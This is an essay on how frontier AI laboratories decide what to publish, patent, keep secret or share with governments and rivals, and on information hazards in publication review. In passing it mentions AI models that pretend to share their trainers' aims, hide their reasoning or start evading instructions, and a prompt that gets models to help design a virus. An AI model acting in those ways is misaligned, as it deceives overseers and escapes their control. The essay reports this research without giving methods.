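# Secrecy, openness and safety review in frontier AI laboratories

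## What a frontier laboratory can disclose, and to whom

A frontier laboratory is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, but which other companies qualify depends on the definition. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines frontier models as the most capable foundation models, which take a great deal of data and computing power to build and serve many applications. Its examples from March 2025 came from eight companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent in China. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, counts five laboratories for late 2025 based on computing power alone.

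Frontier AI laboratories do research, sell products built on it, and mostly judge for themselves whether those products are dangerous. They have reasons to publish their findings, as researchers ordinarily do, and to keep secret whatever gives them a competitive advantage, as businesses ordinarily do. They also have reasons to let only an inspector see hazardous knowledge, as people who handle it have sometimes done. Sometimes all of these reasons apply to the same document.

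### Why the work costs so much

Training a model means feeding it enormous amounts of text, images or other data while software adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. This takes compute, meaning computing power and the chips and data centres that provide it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The main stage of training alone uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

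A laboratory spends far more on developing a model than on its final training run, because that run follows a long period of experimentation. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only around $500 million went into the final runs behind released models. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and other work.

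Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Josh You's count in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The company has also signed infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion and must pay for about 70 per cent of that whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Tully's (2026) report on its filing for a stock market listing, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*.

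OpenAI put 10 per cent of its compute into final training runs. This matters for secrecy because, if most of the money goes on finding out what works, a rival who hears the answer could skip much of the search. Whether rivals do so is harder to show. A company that learns from the leaders should put a larger share of its compute into final runs. Of two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax fits that pattern at 22.6 per cent, but Z.ai, at 12.3 per cent, doesn't. Denain and Wu call the evidence from the three companies inconclusive.

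### Seven objects, five audiences

Disclosure involves many decisions, because a company can reveal different things to different people.

A frontier laboratory can disclose its research ideas, meaning whatever it learned from experiments, including which promising methods turned out to be useless. It can also disclose the training methods, data and compute behind a particular model. The model's weights are a separate item and the most valuable one, since anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. The laboratory can share test results, which cover both what a model does well and what dangerous things it might do, and it can report incidents of misuse, malfunction or breached security. It can also disclose simply that an unreleased model exists.

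*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose, and the average was about 40 points out of 100. The average was 58 a year earlier, but the team had since rewritten its criteria and added companies, so the fall is not all due to companies disclosing less. Developers disclosed least about training data, training compute, and what happens to a model once people use it. They shared more about test results, but often without enough detail on method for an outsider to repeat the test. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, and such overlap can inflate a model's score.

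The grid lists audiences along the top. The public is the widest audience and always includes competitors. Vetted outsiders are people the company has approved, such as academic researchers or professional testers. Governments can receive information that nobody else sees. For example, Anthropic gave the US securities regulator a confidential draft of its listing documents in June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), almost five months before the public version.

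Rival companies need their own column because they learn things that no one meant to tell them. They hear rumours, and they can train a model on the outputs of a better one, a technique called distillation. Denain and Wu recount Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models for this purpose.

A laboratory also chooses what to disclose to its own staff. According to Bengio and colleagues, some developers have committed to protecting their model weights against insiders as well as criminals. That commitment makes little sense unless a laboratory can keep secrets from its employees.

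Material disclosed only to a restricted audience can still reach the public. When Meta announced its Llama model on 24 February 2023, it offered the weights only to researchers and officials who applied and were approved. The weights leaked to the public on 3 March. Björkegren (2026) recounts in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* that Meta first tried to get the copies taken down and then, in July, released the next version for anyone to download.

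### One model, from training to release

An imaginary company plans to build a model named Heron. Long before training starts, a researcher there finds a way of ordering the data that saves a tenth of the compute. The finding goes to publication review, the company's internal procedure for deciding whether, when and in what form research may become public. The reviewers could approve a paper for immediate publication. They could set an embargo, a fixed delay between finishing the research and publishing it, long enough for Heron to reach the market. Or they could keep the method as a trade secret, commercially valuable information that the law protects only as long as its owner takes steps to keep it secret.

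If the researcher had found a shortcut for designing viruses, there would be safety concerns as well as financial ones. Such knowledge is dual use, meaning it can be used both for benefit and for serious harm. Publishing it could create an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information.

The company next collects its data, and it can name the sources, describe them vaguely or say nothing. It has the same choice about the size of the training run. Some companies disclose less than they used to. Wan and colleagues found that AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the compute and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

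When the main run ends, the company has a working model, Heron, that nobody outside knows about, and its engineers start using it to write code. This is internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not it ever goes on sale. Bengio and colleagues single out such systems as especially poorly understood by outsiders. However, a company can disclose that a model exists without giving outsiders access to it. In 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental, unreleased model had solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level. Heron's makers could announce it in the same way, or describe it in a risk report, a periodic written argument about the danger a company's models pose.

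The company now alternates further training with tests, some of which check for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice work towards a biological weapon. Its safety framework is a written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The framework sets a capability threshold, the level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards or further review. Suppose Heron scores just below the threshold. The staff know the score, how hard the testers tried to raise it, and who disagreed with the verdict, but an outsider who sees only "below threshold" knows almost none of this.

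The company can narrow that gap through third-party assessment, in which an outside body with access to non-public information examines the model or the safety claims. The company and the assessors then also have to negotiate what the assessors may publish and what they will redact from their report at the company's request.

The company then decides how to release Heron. It could let people use the model through a chat application or through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests to the model. Both are forms of structured access, in which others use the model under conditions the developer controls, without holding the weights. The company could choose staged release, publishing a weaker or partial version first and watching for misuse before releasing more, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Or it could release the model with "open weights", which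 anyone can download and run. The company can repair or withdraw a model behind an API, but it cannot recall weights that people have already copied. It publishes a system card with whichever version it releases, which reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

Two weeks later a customer uses Heron to break into a hospital's network. A public account would warn other hospitals and might also teach other burglars. The company tells the government everything and the public a little. Its grid might now look like this:

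| | Public | Vetted outsiders | Government | Rivals | Own staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research ideas | One paper, after an embargo | Early draft for academic co-authors | Nothing extra | The paper, plus rumours | Project team |
| Methods and data | A vague paragraph | Nothing extra | A summary | Inferences from Heron's outputs | Training team |
| Compute used | Nothing | Nothing | A total | Guesses | Training team and finance |
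| Weights | Use through an API only | Use with fewer safeguards, for testing | The same as outside testers | Use through an API only | A few engineers |
| Test results | Scores in the system card | Scores and methods | Scores and methods | Scores in the system card | Safety team, in full |
| Incidents | A short notice | Technical details for security firms | Full report | The short notice | Security team |
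| Existence before release | Nothing | Testers, for three weeks | The same three weeks | Rumours | Everyone who used it |

Because a company can publish withheld information later but cannot undo publication, a cautious reviewer will tend to wait. The harm from waiting is easier to overlook. An outside critic who learns of a bad test a year after release can no longer influence the release.

### What "open" leaves out

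When people call a model such as Heron open or closed, they are usually referring to only one row of the table, the weights, and even that row has several positions. Bengio and colleagues describe seven levels of access: no outside use at all, hosted applications, API access, API access with permission to retrain the model for one's own purposes, downloadable weights, weights with data and code under a restrictive licence, and all of these with no restrictions on use. People often call any downloadable model "open source", but most such releases lack the training code and data. Meta's Llama models also carry licence conditions that conventional open-source software does not.

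A company can release its weights publicly and stay secretive about nearly everything else. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open-weight models, averaged 30 points in Wan and colleagues' index. That puts them in the same middle group as OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to their flagship models without releasing the weights. IBM and AI21 Labs, which also release open models, averaged 81, so the availability of a model's weights is a poor guide to how much its developer discloses about what went into it.

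### The scientist's default and the company's

In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the American sociologist Merton (1942) gave the classic account of why scientists think they ought to publish. Merton described four norms, two of which bear directly on disclosure. The first, which Merton called "communism" in the sense of common ownership, is that discoveries belong to the scientific community because they grow out of its joint work, and the discoverer can claim only recognition for them. "Secrecy is the antithesis of this norm," Merton wrote. The chemist Henry Cavendish drew some disapproval for leaving important discoveries unpublished, even though he had nothing to gain by his silence. The second, organised scepticism, is that scientists should suspend judgement on a claim until they have examined it by evidence and logic. Under the other two, scientists should judge claims without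 regard to who makes them and put the common enterprise above personal gain. Working scientists do not always follow these norms, and many keep a new result secret until they can be sure of publishing first.

Nobody expects an ordinary business to justify keeping a process confidential, and a manager who gave it away would have to explain why. Scientists, by contrast, are expected to share their findings. Merton held that common ownership of knowledge is incompatible with treating technology as private property. Both expectations apply to a frontier laboratory, and partial disclosures are the awkward cases. A test score published without its method looks like a shared finding, but sceptics can do little to check it.

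### Norm, policy, pledge and law

When a laboratory says it will publish its safety tests, the sentence can rest on four quite different foundations.

A norm is a shared expectation that colleagues enforce through approval and disapproval. Frontier AI has few settled norms about disclosure. Bommasani and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the industry had not yet agreed on norms for transparency. A company policy is an internal rule, such as the procedure for publication review, that the company can change. A voluntary pledge is a promise to people outside the company, such as OpenAI's founding promise of openness in 2015. A company that breaks a pledge damages its reputation but often faces few other consequences. A legal duty binds the company even if it no longer agrees, and a public authority or a court can enforce it.

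Some cases fit more than one category. A safety framework is a company policy, but publishing it makes it something close to a pledge. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated theirs in 2025. Companies can choose whether to sign the Code of Practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act, but those that sign commit to reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

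Companies rarely disclose what they spend on compute. Scientific norms and public pledges have not changed that, but stock listings have led some companies to do so. Denain and Wu, who named such listings as their best source so far, could make their estimates for MiniMax and Z.ai because both had published their compute spending in order to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October 2026 under the US Securities Act of 1933, a law written to protect investors. The filing disclosed that compute had cost the company $5.6 billion in the second quarter, a figure that Tully highlighted the next day.

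## How much laboratories publish, and commercial secrecy

OpenAI began by promising to behave much like Merton's scientists. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work as papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents with the world. The founders thought they could do this because a non-profit had no shareholders to repay. Donors had pledged $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. In 2024 it spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development.

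OpenAI's promise to publish was less unusual in 2015 than it sounds now. Large technology companies were recruiting academics partly by assuring them that they could keep publishing, according to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* (February 2024). OpenAI presented its motive as new. Fortune (2015), covering the launch, remarked that commercial interests ultimately guided corporate AI research even when companies published it.

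On an early, undated page about its mission, OpenAI pledged that it would "not keep information private for private benefit", but expected eventually to create formal processes for keeping technologies private on safety grounds. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said that it published most of its research, but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in future and the sharing of safety, policy and standards research to become more important. Neither document gives staying ahead of competitors as a reason for secrecy. When OpenAI described GPT-4 in 2023, it cited both competition and safety as reasons for leaving out how it had built the model.

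*Our principles* (Altman, 2026) sets out five principles for OpenAI, none of which is a commitment to publish research. The closest is a promise to be transparent about when, how and why the company's operating principles change. OpenAI still had the 2018 Charter on its website in June 2026, so it had not formally withdrawn the older statement. It's also hard to say whether or when OpenAI broke its 2015 promise to strongly encourage its researchers to publish, because a company can do that and still turn down their papers.

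### The transformer and the DeepMind embargo

In 2017, Google researchers published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer. A transformer is a neural network that calculates how relevant each word in a passage is to the others. In training it processes all the words at once instead of one after another, which made it practical to train on enormous amounts of text. OpenAI built its GPT models on this design.

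In *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, Márquez links this history to Google's later caution about publishing. Google could use every improvement to the transformer that outsiders published before it built its Gemini models, which are also transformers. A Google executive might still understandably regret the transformer paper, but nobody knows how far Google would have got by keeping the transformer secret.

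Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, in 2023. On 1 April 2025 Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris reported in the Financial Times that the merged laboratory had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told them about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The scientists said the aim was to protect the company's competitive edge.

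Under the new rules, DeepMind researchers needed several approvals before they could publish, and certain papers had to wait six months, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). The embargo applied to "strategic" papers on generative AI. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* describes delays of up to six months and says that management blocked some papers outright, including ones with sensitive information about Gemini and some that compared it unfavourably with rivals. DeepMind also stopped some papers about weaknesses in other companies' systems because it did not want to look hostile. One scientist told the Financial Times that a ban on publishing was "a career killer for a researcher".

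DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed but said that it still shared a great deal of research. joshuaberkowitz.us' *Shifting Tides* reports that DeepMind said it was giving researchers clearer guidance at an early stage and still publishing hundreds of papers a year. The two sides could both be right, because the reported embargo covers the papers that would help a competitor most, and a laboratory can hold those back while publishing hundreds of others. So a count of DeepMind's papers wouldn't settle the dispute.

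Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that DeepMind would be unlikely to release something like AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. AlphaFold is a widely used scientific model that predicts the shapes of proteins. A paper on how to train a language model more cheaply, which is roughly what the transformer paper was, may be a better example, because a protein model gives little help to a company building a rival chatbot.

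Little more has come out about the rules since. In August 2026, Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs, startups, new data show* (2026) still relied on the Financial Times to describe them, but reported that the tighter rules had coincided with a loss of staff to rivals. DeepMind was probably not the first laboratory to tighten its rules. More than a year before the Financial Times report, Semafor reported that leading AI companies were asking employees to keep their accomplishments secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers. It attributed the change to the commercial race that followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

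### Counting papers and scoring disclosure

All of this evidence comes from company statements and from insiders, most of them anonymous. Publication counts should be more objective, but they depend heavily on which companies and documents are included.

The number of published AI papers with industry co-authors has nearly doubled since 2000, according to MIT Sloan. But most of that period came before ChatGPT, and a co-authored paper may contain nothing the company wanted to keep secret.

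In a July 2026 preprint, *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*, John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor who studies the reliability of published research, and his colleagues examined 317 AI "unicorns" (private companies worth more than $1 billion). They distinguished papers that a company had led from papers to which its staff had only contributed. Many companies had never led a paper, and citations were concentrated among a few.

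The preprint's count excludes blog posts and technical reports, where frontier laboratories now announce much of their work. A typical unicorn is also not a frontier laboratory. Many unicorns sell an application built on another company's model and may have little science to publish, while Google DeepMind is not a unicorn because it belongs to Google. The preprint is good evidence that new AI companies mostly bypass scientific journals, but weaker evidence that they are hiding discoveries.

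The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures some of what a count of papers misses. Wan and colleagues gave each company one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfied. The indicators cover what goes into a model, the model itself, and what happens after people start to use it. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored highest with 95 points, and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored lowest with 14 each. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presented the results as a fall in openness, though the revision of the index accounts for part of the fall.

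The index awards companies points for documenting their products. A company could therefore score highly without contributing any new ideas to science, and publishing a hundred excellent robotics papers would not raise its score. The Financial Times described useful findings that researchers wanted to publish and managers held back. Only the companies could count these, and neither the index nor the Ioannidis preprint measures them directly.

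### Why a patent protects a drug but hardly a training method

A patent lets an inventor stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time, normally 20 years from the application. In return, the inventor must describe the invention publicly in enough detail for a skilled person to reproduce it. An inventor who expects the state to uphold this right can publish without giving up ownership.

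Patents suit drugs well. A rival chemist can work out the molecule from a tablet, so the company couldn't have kept it secret for long. The patent can cover the molecule itself, and a rival who alters the molecule to avoid the patent may need years of new clinical trials. Anyone who sells a copy openly has to tell a regulator what is in it, which makes the copier easy to find. The drug may also sell for decades, so the company can tolerate a slow patent office.

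US courts refuse patents on abstract ideas, and European law excludes mathematical methods as such. To patent the data-ordering method it discovered, Heron's maker would therefore have to claim a specific technical use of it, and a rival might avoid that claim with an ordering that was just different enough.

Even if the lawyers secure a patent, Heron's maker would not know whom to sue for infringing it. A rival would use the method inside its own data centres, and the finished model's answers would show little about the order in which it received its data. Patent offices also usually publish an application after 18 months, often before deciding on it, and by then the leading laboratories may have moved on to something better. The company would have disclosed its method to competitors and gained very little in return.

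Google obtained a US patent on the transformer in 2019, but its competitors continued to build transformers. This suggests that patents do little to keep a good idea in AI to one company. The absence of a legal fight doesn't prove that the patent was worthless, because large technology companies often hold patents mainly to deter others from suing them.

A trade secret needs no registration and never expires. The owner can sue anyone who obtains it improperly, such as a hacker or a departing employee who copies the files, but not a rival who independently makes the same discovery. Publishing the secret in a paper permanently ends its protection. The owner also has to show that it took reasonable steps to protect the information, so a company that let its staff publish whatever they liked would have a weak case. Trade secret law therefore gives companies a reason to set up publication review.

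A six-month embargo on the method could make a rival spend roughly $250 million more on research compute than if Heron's maker published at once. This estimate assumes that the company has one main rival, which spends $5 billion a year on it, as OpenAI did in 2024, and that the method would save the rival a tenth of that, or $500 million a year. Heron's maker would lose almost nothing by waiting unless someone else published first and took the credit.

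The sum assumes that the secret holds for six months, which it may not. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay based partly on conversations with current and former laboratory employees, reports a former member of OpenAI's technical staff as saying that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally". If that's right, an embargo holds back a well-connected competitor in the same city less than it does a university researcher on another continent.

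Secrecy may also do more damage in AI than in medicine. The economist Neil Thompson told MIT Sloan that academia and industry each do roughly half of pharmaceutical research. Universities can identify new drug targets at a reasonable cost, and companies can pay for the clinical trials. AI research is harder to divide this way because a new function for ChatGPT has to be built on the whole existing model. When a laboratory withholds its methods, outsiders can't simply take over the basic research.

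Patents make it safer for a company to publish, but they don't guarantee that it will. Ioannidis had also worked on an earlier study of health-care unicorns, which found few papers there too, even though patents work in that field. Healthcare Dive cites Intarcia Therapeutics, the most valuable of them at $5.5 billion, which had published six papers on its main product, none with more than 50 citations. The researchers thought the problem might be worse among startups with less money.

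### What a company gains from publishing

Companies sometimes want to publish, most obviously because it helps them recruit. A researcher's papers are a public record of their ability, and a scientist who spends three years on secret work has little to show the next employer. Semafor described how the freedom to publish helped technology companies hire academics, whose published advances then flowed back to the universities. A company that withdraws this freedom has to offer something else, such as more money or compute.

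Reputation is another reason to publish. In interviews for *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study of AI startups, someone at one company said it published its data and models to show that it was "a legitimate scientific company". But the interviews also include a complaint that scientific rigour matters less in the market than marketing and what other companies are doing, so papers may impress potential recruits more than customers.

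A company can also publish to set a standard. If other people adopt its method, they write software for it, find its faults and train students who already know how to use it when the company hires them. If they adopt its safety test, the company can compare itself with rivals on a measure it designed. Publishing a method also prevents others from validly patenting it later.

A company can get these benefits without publishing how it built its best current model. It can recruit with papers on older methods, build a reputation with results in biology or mathematics, and set standards with tests. One would therefore expect a commercial laboratory to publish such work freely but not disclose the data and compute behind its products, which is close to what the transparency index found.

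### Safety research that stays inside

Commercial secrecy is much harder to defend for safety research, which covers work on preventing misuse and on making models reliably do what people intend. If one laboratory finds a way to stop its models from deceiving their users, the public gains most when every laboratory adopts it. Keeping the method secret may leave competitors' users in danger, which is more serious than the sales competitors lose when a company keeps a better chatbot to itself.

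Laboratories publish a lot of safety research. *On closed-door AI safety research* credits Anthropic with work on models that pretend to share their trainers' aims, OpenAI with a warning that models can learn to hide their reasoning, and Google DeepMind with a long paper on its approach to the safety of more general AI. These examples don't show how much safety research the laboratories leave unpublished.

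Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished and that it should do more to publish it. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most research relevant to existential risk does come out. The two statements are compatible because French-Owen was describing a large body of practical work on problems such as hate speech, self-harm and biological weapons, while Gao was describing a much smaller field. Steven Adler, who has left the company, reported pushback on several projects that drew attention to existential risk, and Gao acknowledged that a typical colleague might feel more pressure than Gao did. A former policy researcher said that it was much harder to publish work that raised a problem without offering a solution.

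Two senior Anthropic researchers described their own employer more favorably. One said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even at a commercial cost, though not everything was published. The other said later that researchers were generally free to publish, but that teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. This evidence comes from a handful of conversations, and current employees have reasons to speak well of their employer. It shows that laboratories keep some safety research internal, but not how much or why.

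The reasons are difficult to tell apart from outside, because an innocent and a suspicious one can lead to the same decision. The table pairs explanations that *On closed-door AI safety research* discusses:

| What stays inside | Innocent explanation | Suspicious explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A small improvement to a safeguard | Writing it up takes weeks, and it isn't new enough for a paper | The company wants customers to think that only its models are safe |
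| A method that makes models both safer and more capable | Publication would speed up careless developers too | The company wants the extra capability for itself |
| A safeguard that works but is expensive to run | Engineers are still trying to apply it to the company's own models | Critics would ask why the company doesn't use it |
| An early sign of dangerous behaviour | It may be a false alarm | An unsolved problem looks bad |
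| A method that would satisfy stricter laws | The team is busy with the next release | The company could comply before its rivals |

The innocent explanations probably account for most unpublished safety work, as the essay itself concludes. Some evidence for this is that OpenAI later started a blog for alignment research, meaning research into making AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. OpenAI's *Hello World* describes the blog's purpose as sharing work that "otherwise wouldn't have been published", including sketches and unfinished ideas. If a less formal outlet is enough to get research published, the labour of writing a full paper was at least part of the obstacle. A count of journal articles would miss the work shared on the blog.

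Some research should stay private. A working method for bypassing the safeguards of a model already on sale could immediately help criminals. Published research could also affect future models, because laboratories train them on public text, and a model trained on many descriptions of misbehaving AI might become more likely to misbehave. The researcher Alex Turner calls this "self-fulfilling misalignment". He proposes filtering such text out of the training data, which would let researchers keep publishing.

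The second row of the table is the hardest case. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce what they prefer, began as alignment research. It then made chatbots good enough to sell. A reviewer who foresaw this could have blocked the paper to avoid accelerating AI or to keep a profitable invention secret, and might not have known which reason was stronger.

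Sandhaus and colleagues found in 2025 that people in the self-driving car industry regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage and were reluctant to share crash data. But a self-driving car company can't sell its product until it has shown that the car is safe, so safety knowledge earns it money more directly than it does for a company selling a chatbot. AI laboratories probably have less incentive to keep safety knowledge secret, though that incentive would grow if the law began to demand similar proof from them.

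A law could instead require laboratories to publish safety research, but they might respond by labelling it as something else or doing less of it. *On closed-door AI safety research* proposes such a law and acknowledges this danger.

### Sharing with competitors but not the public

A company that withholds a finding only because it is hazardous should be willing to share it privately with other laboratories, but one that wants to stay ahead will be least willing to share it with them. A private channel between laboratories is therefore useful in itself, and members' use of it would also give some evidence of their motives for withholding findings.

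The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, provides such a channel. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The four founders signed an information-sharing agreement, which the Forum's *Publications* page dates to 28 March 2025, and committed to sharing information about threats, vulnerabilities and capability advances particular to frontier AI. If Heron's maker discovered a prompt that gets models to help design a virus, it could warn the others without publishing the prompt.

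From what is public, however, the agreement appears to cover problems but not solutions. The capabilities of concern include a model's ability to act autonomously, so a member might learn that a competitor's model had started to evade its instructions. It would not necessarily learn how the competitor stopped it, which is the knowledge a company has the most commercial reason to keep secret. The full text is not public, so it is unclear how binding the commitments are and what happens to a member that ignores them.

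The Frontier Model Forum followed the agreement with a progress update in February 2026 and a brief on information sharing and incident response that May. In February it also issued a brief on adversarial distillation, meaning distillation without the permission of the model's developer. The members' commercial interests and safety concerns coincide on that subject, so it is a poor test of whether they will share something that costs them money. University researchers gain little from a private exchange, because they still have to guess which safety problems the laboratories have already solved and may spend a year solving one again.

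## Withholding research because it could cause harm

A laboratory that withholds a finding for safety reasons is predicting what other people would do with it. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) catalogues a very broad range of ways in which true information can cause harm. A family's holiday dates are an information hazard to the family if a burglar learns them, and a trade secret is one to its owner if a competitor learns it. A company can therefore accurately describe almost anything valuable it knows as an information hazard.

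To justify secrecy as a protection for the public, the company has to defend four narrower claims:

1. The finding would help someone who wants to do harm.
2. It would help attackers more than it helped the people defending against them.
3. The attackers would not soon get it in some other way.
4. The laboratory can actually keep it from them.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a framework for judging such claims. They considered only how publishing affects security and deliberately left out its other effects, such as speeding up science and letting outsiders see what laboratories are working on. A paper could therefore help attackers more than defenders and still be worth publishing.

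### What an attacker gets from a paper

Bostrom distinguishes three ways in which a publication can help an attacker. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable reader can develop alone, and sometimes just learning that something is possible is enough to help. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already public. Attackers have many options and don't know which are best, so a safety team that announces its greatest worry can help them choose.

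Most people who read a dangerous paper could not use it to cause harm. An attacker has to come across the work, understand it, and have whatever else the attack requires. Very capable attackers may not need the paper, because they could make the discovery themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publication matters most to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a finding but not to make it.

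Who gains a new ability from a publication depends on what the laboratory publishes. A scientific insight mostly helps strong research groups that had nearly found it themselves. Code helps weaker groups, since a strong one could rewrite it from the paper. Weights help people who couldn't afford to train the model. These differences are a reason to publish some parts and withhold others, and they make a blanket refusal to publish harder to defend.

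Secrecy can also attract the attention it was meant to avoid. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

### Why AI may differ from software security

People who find flaws in software usually tell the maker first, wait for a patch, and then publish. Shevlane and Dafoe explain why this tends to favour defenders. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to most users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret would not protect anyone for long.

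A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, to study machine-written fake news and help people detect it. The team published the code, gave the larger models' weights to researchers who asked by email, and released those weights to everyone some months later. They argued that malicious people could easily build their own version and that nobody can prepare a defence against an attack they don't understand.

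The objection to withholding is a good one wherever a defence exists. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that misuse of AI often exploits people's habits instead of code. In one case, criminals tricked a company by imitating a chief executive's voice over the telephone. They exploited the habit of recognising colleagues by voice, which is useful and can't be removed by an update. Shevlane and Dafoe compare this with a 2003 paper on how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Its author, who came from computer security, published it in the usual way for that field. Locksmiths called this irresponsible because the only complete remedy was to replace the locks.

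Software that detects AI output has limits as a defence. When the Grover team removed the articles that its detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect unless the detector could train on many new examples. A detector for cloned voices might have to listen to everyone's calls, and it would sometimes flag real voices as fake.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They reason from examples and have no measurements. The conclusion also depends on the kind of misuse. If an AI model's most dangerous skill is breaking into computers, the weaknesses it exploits are in software and can be patched. But a model could produce thousands of flaw reports where a researcher might produce one, and someone has to repair each flaw, so defenders need time more than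 they need permanent secrecy.

### "Someone else will publish it anyway"

Researchers often say that a dangerous result would soon come out even if they withheld it. Attackers might discover it themselves, hear it from other attackers or read it in somebody else's paper.

Shevlane and Dafoe accept that it matters whether people who would misuse research could do it themselves, but they think this argument is overused. A government that runs disinformation campaigns may well employ researchers who could do the work, but most fraudsters don't. A laboratory should consider everyone who might misuse the result, not just the most capable. Far more groups can rebuild a model from a paper that describes it than could have come up with the idea.

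Some argue that researchers deciding whether to publish should disregard other people's papers and ask what they would want the whole field to do. Otherwise, everyone can justify publishing by pointing to everyone else. This is a sensible rule for a profession, but it doesn't help a laboratory predict what withholding its own result will achieve. If a rival publishes the same result next month, the laboratory has delayed publication by only a month. That delay may help a great deal if defenders use it to prepare, but it won't help if they don't know they should.

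Publication may also be less useful as a defence if defenders can discover the relevant insight themselves. A company like Facebook, which already employed many AI researchers and spent heavily on preventing misuse of its platform, would probably do so.

### Ten laboratories and one mistake

Even if a laboratory keeps a dangerous finding secret, attackers may still learn of it, because other laboratories may make the same discovery and publish it. Suppose that ten laboratories make the discovery, and each decides independently and in good faith whether publishing would be safe. If each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it would, the chance that all ten withhold the finding is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore about 65 per cent.

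Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They give the chance that at least one agent wrongly goes ahead as 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is each agent's chance of doing so and N is the number of agents. If p is 10 per cent, the chance is 41 per cent with five laboratories, the number Epoch AI counted for late 2025, and 88 per cent with 20. To bring the risk from ten laboratories down to 10 per cent, each would have to cut its error rate to about 1 per cent.

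In this example, the most optimistic laboratory decides for everyone, even though none of them is greedy or careless. The most optimistic laboratory is also likely to be more mistaken when there are more laboratories. The 65 per cent figure assumes that their errors are independent. Frontier laboratories hire from one another and read the same papers, so they may make the same mistakes, in which case the real figure would be lower. If all ten always made the same judgement, it would be 10 per cent.

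Bostrom and colleagues suggest three kinds of remedy. The laboratories could share their evidence and reasoning before deciding. A laboratory that can't consult the others could demand a larger expected benefit before it publishes, since its decision to publish will only matter if all the others withhold the research. Or all of them could accept a collective decision. In the example, the chance that six or more of the ten laboratories are wrong is about 0.015 per cent, so a majority vote would almost remove the problem. However, someone would have to describe the hazard to the other nine before the vote, and some of them may not have known about it.

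The same arithmetic can also produce too much secrecy. If any one person can block a project, the most pessimistic person decides for everyone. If a harmless paper needs five approvals and each reviewer independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, the company will block it 41 per cent of the time. DeepMind's reported requirement for several approvals could have this effect even if every reviewer is reasonable. An industry could therefore publish too many dangerous findings, because any one laboratory can release them, while each company publishes too few safe ones.

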